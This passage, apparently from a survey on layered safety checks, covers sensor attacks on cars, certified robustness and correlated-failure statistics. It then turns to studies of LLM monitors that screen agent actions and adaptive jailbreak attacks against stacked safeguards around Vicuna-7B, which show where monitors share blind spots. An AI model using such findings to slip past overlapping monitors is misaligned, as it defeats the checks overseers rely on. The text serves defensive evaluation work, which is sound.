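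When Wang and colleagues took the whole vehicle's behaviour into account, one detector's overall miss rate rose from 41% to 62%, while the rate of stop-sign violations at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. Across the cases they tested, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

The reassuring result for stop signs didn't extend to pedestrians either. An existing attack that hid pedestrians led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs without such changes and in 82% with them. So the 0% figure reflects the attacks available at the time and how they interacted with that tracker, and treating it as a general property of cars would be risky.

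Tracking can also make an attack more effective. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They agree that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, since combining sensors or tracking objects over time can filter out the error. But a tracker can also turn patchy false detections into a continuous object, and a prediction component can extend a small position error into a future collision. For example, it is difficult to create a convincing false vehicle within 5 metres of a modern car. One farther away may be easier to create, and the car may brake just as hard if it predicts that the false vehicle will cut in.

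Memory also both hinders and helps attackers in the traffic-sign recognition of ordinary production cars. These systems can store a sign by its location, so hiding a real sign for a few frames may achieve nothing if the car has already recognised it. But a fake sign needs to fool the system only briefly, because the system may then store it. The first large-scale test of such systems found that some published attacks worked every time against certain functions, but this success did not generalise to other commercial systems.

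*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a later test on two production cars, in which a false speed limit or warning appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. The researchers moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. A wrong speed limit on the display is a failure of the sign-recognition system, but it is dangerous only if the car changes its speed or the driver trusts the display.

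Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that component-level errors are a poor guide to driving failures, even without an attacker. They studied 72 disturbances to camera and lidar data, such as fog, glare and sensor noise. The disturbances that ran fast enough were tested on a Volkswagen driving at 20 km/h along a city street. Simulated raindrops caused fairly large steering errors on recorded data, but the car completed the route with the raindrops at their highest intensity. One image filter caused only an eighth of the raindrops' average error, yet at its highest intensity it led to a collision after 96% of the route.

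The lidar system gave equally mixed results. One method of thinning the lidar data removed about a quarter of detections without causing a failure, while one kind of noise left 96% of detections intact but made the car fail at every intensity. In the runs it completed, the car detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of frames on average, but it briefly lost some vehicles before detecting them again. Short gaps like these may explain why the average detection rate predicted failures so poorly.

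### Certified robustness

Defenders can sometimes prove that small changes to an input won't matter. A classifier is certifiably robust for an input if no change up to a stated size, usually written ε, can alter the input's label. If a model estimates a position instead of a label, the proof gives lower and upper limits for the estimate.

At each step, the system in *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) computes the range of estimates that the perception network could have produced if an attacker had changed each value in the image by up to ε. It widens this range by the network's ordinary error, and a safety filter then checks the proposed action against every state in the range. If the action could be unsafe in any of them, the filter chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome.

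In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing on a runway, an attack on the camera images made the unprotected aircraft leave the runway. With GUARDIAN, it stayed on the runway, and each step took about 0.03 seconds. In a second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distance to landmarks. Under attack, a standard filter that treated the estimate as correct failed to keep the vehicle safe, while GUARDIAN kept it safe in every run.

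The guarantee covers only changes up to ε. A sticker that completely changes a small part of an image falls outside it, even if the rest of the image stays the same. The estimate of the network's ordinary error comes from calibration after training, so a situation that the calibration data didn't cover could put the true state outside the range. The method also becomes impractical for complicated systems, because the computation needed to prepare the filter grows exponentially with the number of variables. The runway images were only 8 by 16 pixels.

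It is hard to choose how to measure the size of a change to text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Position* (2025) argues that security problems in language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than earlier ones. This is partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure.

### Adversarial training and testers who adapt

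Adversarial training doesn't need a proof, and developers can use it on large models. Training on a wide range of disturbed inputs can also help in natural conditions. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera-based driving model on artificially disturbed images, it handled real rain and glare better and drove no worse in good conditions. But such training mainly covers the kinds of input developers thought to include. The Go program KataGo still had the same basic weakness after training against the attack that had exposed it.

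*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) followed up with three defences, including a different type of neural network. A defended program withstood the original attack, but the paper still calls good worst-case performance an unsolved problem. It says a robust program should withstand both known attacks and new opponents trained with little computing power.

Defenders can check whether a defence withstands deliberate evasion only by using testers who know how it works and adapt their attacks to it. A fixed list of old attacks becomes less informative once developers have trained against it. If skilled testers fail, their failure is useful evidence of how much effort an attack takes, but it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

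Testers also need to vary the type of fault. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) compared five filters for a simulated humanoid robot. One filter performed much worse when the researchers added noise to the distances it received, but had the fewest collisions when they delayed its information. The results are preliminary, but a ranking from either test alone would have been misleading.

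A good result may also no longer hold after engineers update a model or its hardware. Gao and colleagues list which safety guarantees must be checked again after such an update as an open problem. They also point out that verifying who sent a message doesn't show that its content is true. If an attacker fools the car's perception system, a filter can confirm that a description came from that system and still act on false information.

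## Why can the failure rates of two checks not simply be multiplied?

The failure rates of two checks can be multiplied only if the second check is no more likely than usual to miss a case that the first has missed. If that holds and each check misses 1% of dangerous cases, both will miss one case in 10,000. But some cases are difficult for almost any check, so misses tend to coincide, and the joint miss rate can be many times the product.

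The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that every check in a stack lets through. For two checks, A and B, it is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

The multiplication argument replaces the last term with B's overall miss rate. People who deploy AI agents use this argument, according to Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. If a set of rules misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a language model misses 10.5%, the argument predicts that together they miss about 1.4%. (The next section covers what such stacks miss in practice.)

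### Some cases are harder than others

The standard analysis comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs them all and accepts the majority's answer. Supporters hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that teams can't be relied on to do so, even if they never influence each other.

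Their model applies equally well to safety checks. Each dangerous case x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that an independently built check will miss it. Two such checks both miss that case with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of this over all dangerous cases:

joint miss rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The variance measures how much cases differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult.

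Suppose that the chance of a check missing a dangerous case is 0.001 for 99% of cases and 0.5 for the other 1%, the difficult ones. The average check misses 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6% of cases. Multiplying the two checks' miss rates would give a joint miss rate of about 0.0036%. The actual rate is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.25%, which is 70 times as high. If the first check misses a case, the case is probably one of the difficult ones, so the chance that the second check also misses it rises from 0.6% to 42%.

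Further checks help much less than multiplication suggests, because each one catches only half of the remaining difficult cases:

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if misses were independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 167 |
| 2 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 800 |
| 4 | 1 in 780 million | 1 in 1,600 |

Two checks can each miss few cases and still not be independent. In this model, checks that each miss 10% of every kind of case would be independent, but the much better checks in the table are not.

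Eckhardt and Lee gave a software example in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. If difficulty varied across inputs as much as they considered plausible, reaching that rate would take seventeen versions. They had to assume how much difficulty varied because nobody had measured it.

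If more than half of all programs would fail on a certain input, adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely. A stack in which any check can block an action avoids this problem, but each added check can produce more false alarms.

### When every filter reads the same description

The difficulty of a case is 1 if all the filters rely on a description that omits the danger. In the earlier invented risk calculation, the filter let through 6,000 of the planner's 104,990 unsafe proposals (5.7%), and 5,000 of those misses came from bad descriptions.

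Suppose engineers add a second, independently built filter that reads the same description. About 5,010 unsafe actions would get through both filters, far more than the roughly 340 predicted by squaring the 5.7% failure rate. The second filter would stop nearly all of the 1,000 ordinary misses but none of the other 5,000, and a hundred more filters of the same kind would not stop those either.

Engineers can find part of this effect by testing each kind of case separately. The filter in the pedestrian table missed 1 of 90 dangerous cases with summer clothes and 4 of 10 with winter clothes, or 5% overall. For two independently built filters with those rates, squaring 5% gives a joint miss rate of 0.25%. Squaring each season's rate first, then averaging over all 100 cases, gives 1.6%.

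Even 1.6% is probably too low, because difficulty also varies within each season. A pedestrian in a dark winter coat at night is harder to detect than one in a red coat at noon. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) suggest that regulators treat such a figure as the lowest joint miss rate a developer may claim without further evidence, which here would be 1.6%.

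### Checks built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same range of methods, so the same cases are difficult for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes:

joint miss rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

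The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both checks. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than independent checks would.

For example, suppose that dangerous cases come in two equally common kinds. Checks produced by method A miss 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second, and those produced by method B do the reverse. Method C's checks are much worse, missing 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second.

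| Pair of checks | Product of average miss rates | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and another A, built separately | 1% | 1.81% |
| A and B | 1% | 0.19% |
| A and C | 5% | 4.1% |

Checks A and B together miss about a fifth as many cases as independent checks would. A and C also miss fewer cases than independent checks would, because C is relatively better where A is weak. But C misses so many cases that a second A would be a better choice than C. Low correlation between two checks is therefore not enough to make them a good pair.

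Littlewood and Miller proved that when several methods are equally good on average, a stack in which any one check is enough should spread its checks across them as evenly as possible. With five checks and three methods, using A twice, B twice and C once is better than using A three times and B and C once each. Majority voting among three checks has no such simple rule, and using different methods can even make the system worse.

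Negative covariance is hard to exploit in practice because engineers would have to know in advance which cases are difficult for each method, and they rarely do. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They still recommend using different methods, because lowering the covariance makes the pair more reliable even if it stays positive, provided the individual checks are equally good.

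### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from the same specification, for the part of a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

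The researchers ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of cases, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given the individual failure rates, independence would have produced about 126. The test statistic was 100.51, when anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Some cases caused many programs to fail:

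| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

More than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but these students forgot about 180 degrees. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

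The students' backgrounds don't easily explain the pattern. Every shared fault the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities, which are on opposite sides of the country. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, which would fit if some of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

### The dispute over the experiment

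Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which separate teams had produced few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the UCLA experiments had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined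 how this had happened in the 27 programs.

The strongest reply to the critics was *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of them. The group tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that they fail independently. It developed the programs much as UCLA had, so Knight and Leveson's procedure alone can't explain the finding. Both experiments still relied on university programmers and fairly small programs.

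Extra versions can still reduce failures when their failures are not independent. Among Knight and Leveson's programs, majority votes of three failed on 0.004% of cases on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs. If the failures had been independent, a rough calculation from the individual rates puts the figure for majority votes at about 0.0001%.

In their review, Littlewood and colleagues concluded that several versions were more reliable on average than one in every controlled experiment they knew of. In an experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. But averages are a poor guide to a particular system. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, some groups of three programs were less reliable than some single programs. The review's main practical conclusion is that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions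 and can't assume that they fail independently.

Airbus used separately developed software versions (N-version programming) in its A320, A330 and A340 flight controls, but did not rely on them for certification. Boeing decided against this approach for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. US aviation guidance discourages using N-version programming as the main route to reliable software because its effect is hard to quantify, according to *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

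Language models have largely removed the other obstacle to N-version programming, its cost, because they can write many versions of a program cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that this has revived interest in the idea. Versions from one model may well share more mistakes than versions from 27 students, so the question of independence applies to them at least as much.

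### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often allow for shared failures with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause, such as corrosion or a bad maintenance procedure, and so affect its partner as well. If each of two channels fails with probability p, the pair fails with a probability of roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each check fails on one demand in 1,000 (p = 0.001) and 5% of those failures have causes common to both checks (β = 5%), common causes add 0.00005 to the pair's failure probability and independent failures add only 0.0000009. The pair therefore fails about once in 20,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives once in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 50.

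The error from multiplying failure rates grows as the channels become more reliable. If engineers make each channel ten times as reliable without changing β, the pair becomes only about ten times as reliable, not a hundred times as multiplication predicts, and the product is now too low by a factor of 500. For channels that fail 10% of the time, a beta factor of 5% hardly matters.

In the oil and gas industry, values such as 5% came mostly from expert judgement and from nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and suggested 12% for shutdown valves and 20% for fire dampers. A 2013 industry handbook had given 5% for both. At 20%, the pair in the example would fail about 200 times as often as multiplying the failure rates would give.

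Some of the installations had no common-cause failures in a group of components, while others had an excessive number, so an industry average can be badly wrong for a particular site. Hauge and colleagues provide checklists for adjusting the average.

The beta factor was designed for physical equipment, where a cause such as corrosion can be found and treated. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to software by looking for features that could make redundant components fail together. For classifiers, a single number hides how much the overlap in misses depends on the mix of cases. In the example with two levels of difficulty, one check misses 42% of the cases that the other misses, but that figure would change if difficult cases became more common, even if neither check changed.

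### A road hazard and a system failure together

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a study by City, University of London and Intel, models an accident as requiring a road hazard and a system failure at the same time. A car whose perception fails on an empty road will usually be fine, and so will a car that meets a hazard while everything works.

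The simulated car starts in normal conditions. When a hazard appears, the car either detects it or misses it. A missed hazard can lead to an accident, disappear by itself, or be detected late, when braking may no longer be enough. The car can also react to a hazard that isn't there. Each change of state has its own rate or probability, and the model uses these to calculate the chance of an accident over thousands of hours of driving.

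Some of those numbers can come from ordinary traffic. The researchers used drone recordings of German motorways and counted a situation as hazardous if moderate braking or acceleration by the cars involved could lead to a collision within five seconds. They found more than 16,000 such hazards, and the curve they fitted to the data implies that the average hazard lasts about four seconds. They took the duration of perception errors from a separate set of driving data.

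The researchers found that perception and safety monitors have to be very reliable to meet the target of at most one severe accident in 100,000 hours, but that they can fail more often than the target rate because many failures happen when there is no hazard. It is easy to overestimate how much this helps.

Suppose a car faces a hazard 1% of the time and its perception fails 1% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.01% of the time. But heavy rain can both create hazards and blind cameras. If perception fails during 20% of the time spent in hazards, the two coincide 0.2% of the time, or 20 times as often, even if the overall failure rate is 1%.

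The model avoids this mistake if engineers give it the probability of overlooking a hazard when one is present, rather than the failure rate over all driving. Popov and colleagues still simplify by assuming that overlooked hazards last about as long as others, although they acknowledge that hard-to-recognise hazards may be of a different kind.

### How much testing a low joint rate needs

Engineers can avoid assumptions about independence by testing the whole stack. If its joint miss rate is p, the chance of no joint misses in n random dangerous cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a stack has no joint misses in n such cases, engineers can be 95% confident that its joint miss rate is below 3/n.

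To show with 95% confidence that both checks miss the same case less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without a joint miss. A single joint miss raises that number by more than half. For any rate p, the test takes about 3/p cases at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of 46,000 demands without a failure for a rate of 1 in 10,000, and report that engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency.

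Testing can't practically confirm very low failure rates. Aviation rules are usually taken to require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Confirming that would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also can't establish that failures are independent at such low rates.

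This explains much of the appeal of multiplication. Engineers could test two checks on 3,000 cases each, show that each misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, and claim a joint rate below one in a million. Testing the pair directly would take 3 million cases. The assumption of independence replaces almost all of that testing, and nothing in the two separate tests supports it. (A later section examines this argument for cars with two sensing systems.)

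It takes much less testing to discover that two checks are dependent. In the example with two levels of difficulty, 10,000 random dangerous cases would produce about 25 joint misses, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. If engineers already know which cases are difficult, 100 of those would produce about 25. But they have to run both checks on the same cases and record which ones each check misses, because the overlap can't be calculated from two separate miss rates.

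## How often do several AI safety checks miss the same cases?

Language models that screen the same actions tend to miss the same dangerous ones, so adding a second model protects much less than multiplying their miss rates would predict. Fixed text rules and a language model have far fewer misses in common, at least when nobody is trying to get past both. The most direct evidence comes from Yang, who tested whether miss rates multiply this way in checks for AI agents.

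### Four language models and 174 rules

Yang used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, mostly commands and code, each labeled with the right verdict. The label was "block" for 560 actions, "allow" for 379 and "warn" for 180.

Five checks evaluated every action. One was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for particular patterns. The other four were language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each check could return allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the action to a person. In the figures below, a check misses a dangerous action if it returns allow or warn, unless stated otherwise.

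Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, we would expect them to miss about 6 of the same actions (1.1%). They missed the same 29 (5.2%).

The rules did slightly worse than either model, missing 13.4%. But only 7 actions (1.3%) got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Pairing Opus with the rules was therefore much safer than pairing it with Haiku, even though Haiku was more accurate than the rules.

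### Correlation and equivalent layers

The usual measure of overlap between two checks is the correlation φ (phi). If the checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, then:

φ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

φ is 0 if the two checks' misses are independent, 1 if they miss exactly the same cases, and negative if their misses overlap less often than chance would predict. For Haiku and Opus, φ is (0.0518 − 0.0111) / 0.0943, or about 0.43. For the rules and Opus, it is about −0.02.

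To express the overlap as an amount of protection, Yang calculates how many independent checks would give the same joint miss rate. If n independent checks each miss a share g of cases, all of them miss gⁿ. Solving for n gives:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of p₁p₂.

- Haiku and Opus: ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3 layers
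- The rules and Opus: ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1 layers

The second figure is slightly above 2 because the pair missed 7 actions, when about 8 would be expected if their misses were independent. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges together were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules paired with any one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Using models from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions, and pairing it with another judge was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

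The rules still overlapped with the judges much less than the judges did with one another when Yang reran the Anthropic judges with fixed model versions. The rerun was useful because a different version of Opus from the one requested had answered 50 of the 112 batches in the main experiment. Individual miss rates did change a lot. For example, an older version of Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions, while the newer one had missed 95.

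None of this proves that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang decided in advance to call a pair independent only if the data ruled out more than a twofold change in the odds of one check missing a case when the other had missed it. No pair met this standard, and three of the four had too few misses to meet it even if the checks had been perfectly independent.

### What an extra check catches

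The table shows how many of the 560 dangerous actions got past different stacks of checks in the main experiment, and how many would be expected to if the checks missed cases independently.

| Stack | Predicted misses | Actual misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus | – | 59 |
| Opus and Haiku | 6 | 29 |
| Opus, Haiku and Sonnet | 1 | 26 |
| Opus, Haiku, Sonnet and the rules | 0.1 | 4 |
| Opus and the rules | 8 | 7 |

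Sonnet caught only 3 of the 29 actions that the other two models had missed. The rules then caught 22 of the remaining 26.

A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how many more dangerous actions it would catch when added to other checks. Yang extended the rules with a pack written for cloud services, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting review as a miss. But the extended rules caught no more than the original ones when added to any stack of three judges, because the judges had already caught the actions that the pack newly blocked. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, but it caught two or three of the actions missed by each stack of three judges.

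The results also depend on whether a "review" verdict counts as catching the action. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review, far more than any other check. If a person handles these, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of dangerous actions and is easily the best judge. If nobody does, it misses 9.8%, which is typical of this group.

Counting review as a miss instead of a catch reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting it as a catch favoured GPT-5.5 every time. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 of the 26 actions that the three Anthropic models had missed, but it blocked only 13 and sent the other 8 to review. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many of those 8 a person would have stopped. The comparison between Haiku and the rules doesn't depend on how review is counted. With review counted as a miss, Opus and Haiku together missed 35 actions, while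 Opus and the rules still missed 7.

### Rules on unfamiliar material

The rules performed well partly because their developers had tuned them on one collection of test actions and added rules after failures on another. On each of those two collections, the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions. On the third, which covers areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%).

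At that rate, the rules would let through about half of whatever a judge misses, even if the two were fully independent.

Yang also tried the checks on another team's collection of risky code. With review counted as a miss, the rules missed 431 of 558 samples and the judges each missed 336 to 407. The rules' misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with one another, but the rule-judge pairs were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

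None of these tests included an attacker who adapted their actions to get past the checks, so a score near two layers doesn't guarantee that the checks would stop one.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied how often safeguards miss the same harmful requests when an attacker adapts to them. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One was a guard model, and two were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The others included filters on the user's text and an added instruction to be cautious. An automated attack adapted to each safeguard separately to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and the researchers recorded which requests succeeded.

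Two safeguards could fail on the same requests just because the attack works better on some requests than on others. To account for this, the researchers ran the attack three times with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The average correlation (φ) between runs was 0.620. The correlation between two safeguards' failures would have to exceed that level before it could count as evidence of a weakness specific to the pair.

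No pair of checks measurably exceeded the baseline φ of 0.620 between unprotected runs. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which would look like a serious shared weakness without that baseline. Only five of these pairs were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, while the comparisons between unprotected runs varied by up to 0.094.

The six pairs that included the guard model had φ between 0.014 and 0.110. The attack got past the guard in only 3% of attempts, which left few misses that could overlap with those of other safeguards. These low values therefore aren't enough to conclude that the guard has unusually different blind spots. A different attack got past it in 19% of attempts with about a thirtieth of the search effort, so a safeguard's measured strength and its correlation with other safeguards can depend on the attack.

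Much of the overlap came from differences between the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The same adjustment removed 48% of the overlap under the second attack method, and 34% when they repeated the original attack on Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily.

These figures compare the safeguards by request, but the attack could word the same request differently for each one. In a working stack, every safeguard receives the same wording, so the researchers also ran all seven on a shared set of 800 attack inputs. A text filter and one of the probes had a φ of 1 on these inputs, but only because neither blocked any of them. Each also had a φ of 1 with the unprotected model. Without that comparison, the two would have looked like safeguards that blocked some attacks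 but had identical blind spots.

Finally, the researchers attacked whole stacks of safeguards. Without the guard model, the best single safeguard let through 65% of attempts. When the six remaining safeguards were tested separately, 47% of attempts got past all six, but 57% succeeded against the assembled stack. The stack was better than its best member, but by less than half as much as the separate tests implied.

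Combining safeguards also made false alarms worse than expected. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83. Those 83 included 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards change the instructions or text that the model receives, so they can affect one another in ways that a table of individual misses doesn't capture.

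### Shared errors across language models

Larger studies of language models also find overlapping errors, mostly on tasks other than safety checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

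Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

How well two stacked safety checks work depends on how often both miss the same case, which these percentages don't measure. For a dangerous action, a check's only possible wrong answer is often "safe". When that is the case, two checks that are both wrong always agree. Shared wrong answers are still a warning sign, because they suggest that the models go wrong for similar reasons.

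*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. The study compared 130 models using a score that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the study doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

When one model checks another's work, it may accept mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tended to resemble the judges, which explains part of the correlation, but a significant link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

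In one case, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a large Llama model was right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Adding more judges helps less and less if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average φ between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

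effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

If the average correlation between judges' errors (φ) stayed at 0.391, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391). The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

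*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges that compared pairs of chatbot answers. The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges overall, and to 2.9 on a safety dataset. Two copies of a model that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore reduced the overlap in errors but left much of it.

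Values for effective votes and equivalent layers aren't comparable, because effective votes describe a panel whose opinions are combined and equivalent layers describe a stack in which any one check can stop an action.

### Hard cases or shared weaknesses?

There are at least two possible explanations for why all three Anthropic judges missed the same 26 dangerous actions. The text of those actions may contain so little sign of danger that almost any check would miss them, or the three models may have learned the same mistaken idea from similar training. Both explanations fit the result, but they call for different remedies. A different kind of check can help if the models share a weakness, while cases that are hard for every check may need better information about the situation.

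To separate the explanations, researchers need a measure of each case's difficulty that doesn't depend on the weaknesses of the checks they are studying, and neither safeguard study had one. For each pair of judges, Yang estimated a case's difficulty from how many other checks missed it. When those checks were the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% of the excess overlap, or 62% if review counted as a miss. When the rules were also included, these figures fell to 32% and 48%.

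The other judges may share the weakness in question. If they do, the cases it affects will look hard, and the estimate will count a shared weakness as difficulty. The rules avoid this problem, but the cases they miss are a poor guide to what is hard for a language model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often a request succeeded against the unprotected model. But all seven safeguards protected that model, and several relied on its behaviour or internal activity. A request might succeed easily because of a flaw in the model that also weakens those safeguards, and adjusting for difficulty would remove that effect too. The overlap that remains after the adjustment could come from a shared mechanism, the way the requests were chosen, or errors by the automated grader that decided which attacks had succeeded. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers would have to change the underlying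 model while keeping the safeguards the same.

Kohli measured each question's difficulty by how much the 100 people who answered it disagreed. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the questions more finely. This fits the idea that models share weaknesses that people don't have. But questions that divide people aren't necessarily hard for language models, so the measure may miss much of the relevant difficulty.

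It may be impossible to cleanly separate cases that are hard for language models from weaknesses that language models share. In Littlewood and Miller's model, discussed in the previous section, each method has its own difficult cases, so the two can be the same thing. The rules caught 22 of the 26 actions that the three judges missed, so most were not hard for every kind of check. This evidence isn't decisive, because the developers had adjusted the rules to much of the test material.

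How hard a case is also depends on the information a check receives. Yang normally hid a written description of each action because it often named the threat. When the DeepSeek judge received these descriptions on the unfamiliar collection, its misses fell from 7 to 0, counting review as a miss. The descriptions gave away too much for this to be a fair test of the judge, but those seven actions were not hard for a judge with the right information.

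### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

The same question applies to the techniques developers use to make the model itself safe. Dung and Mai (2025) examine it through argument in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and do not measure any failures.

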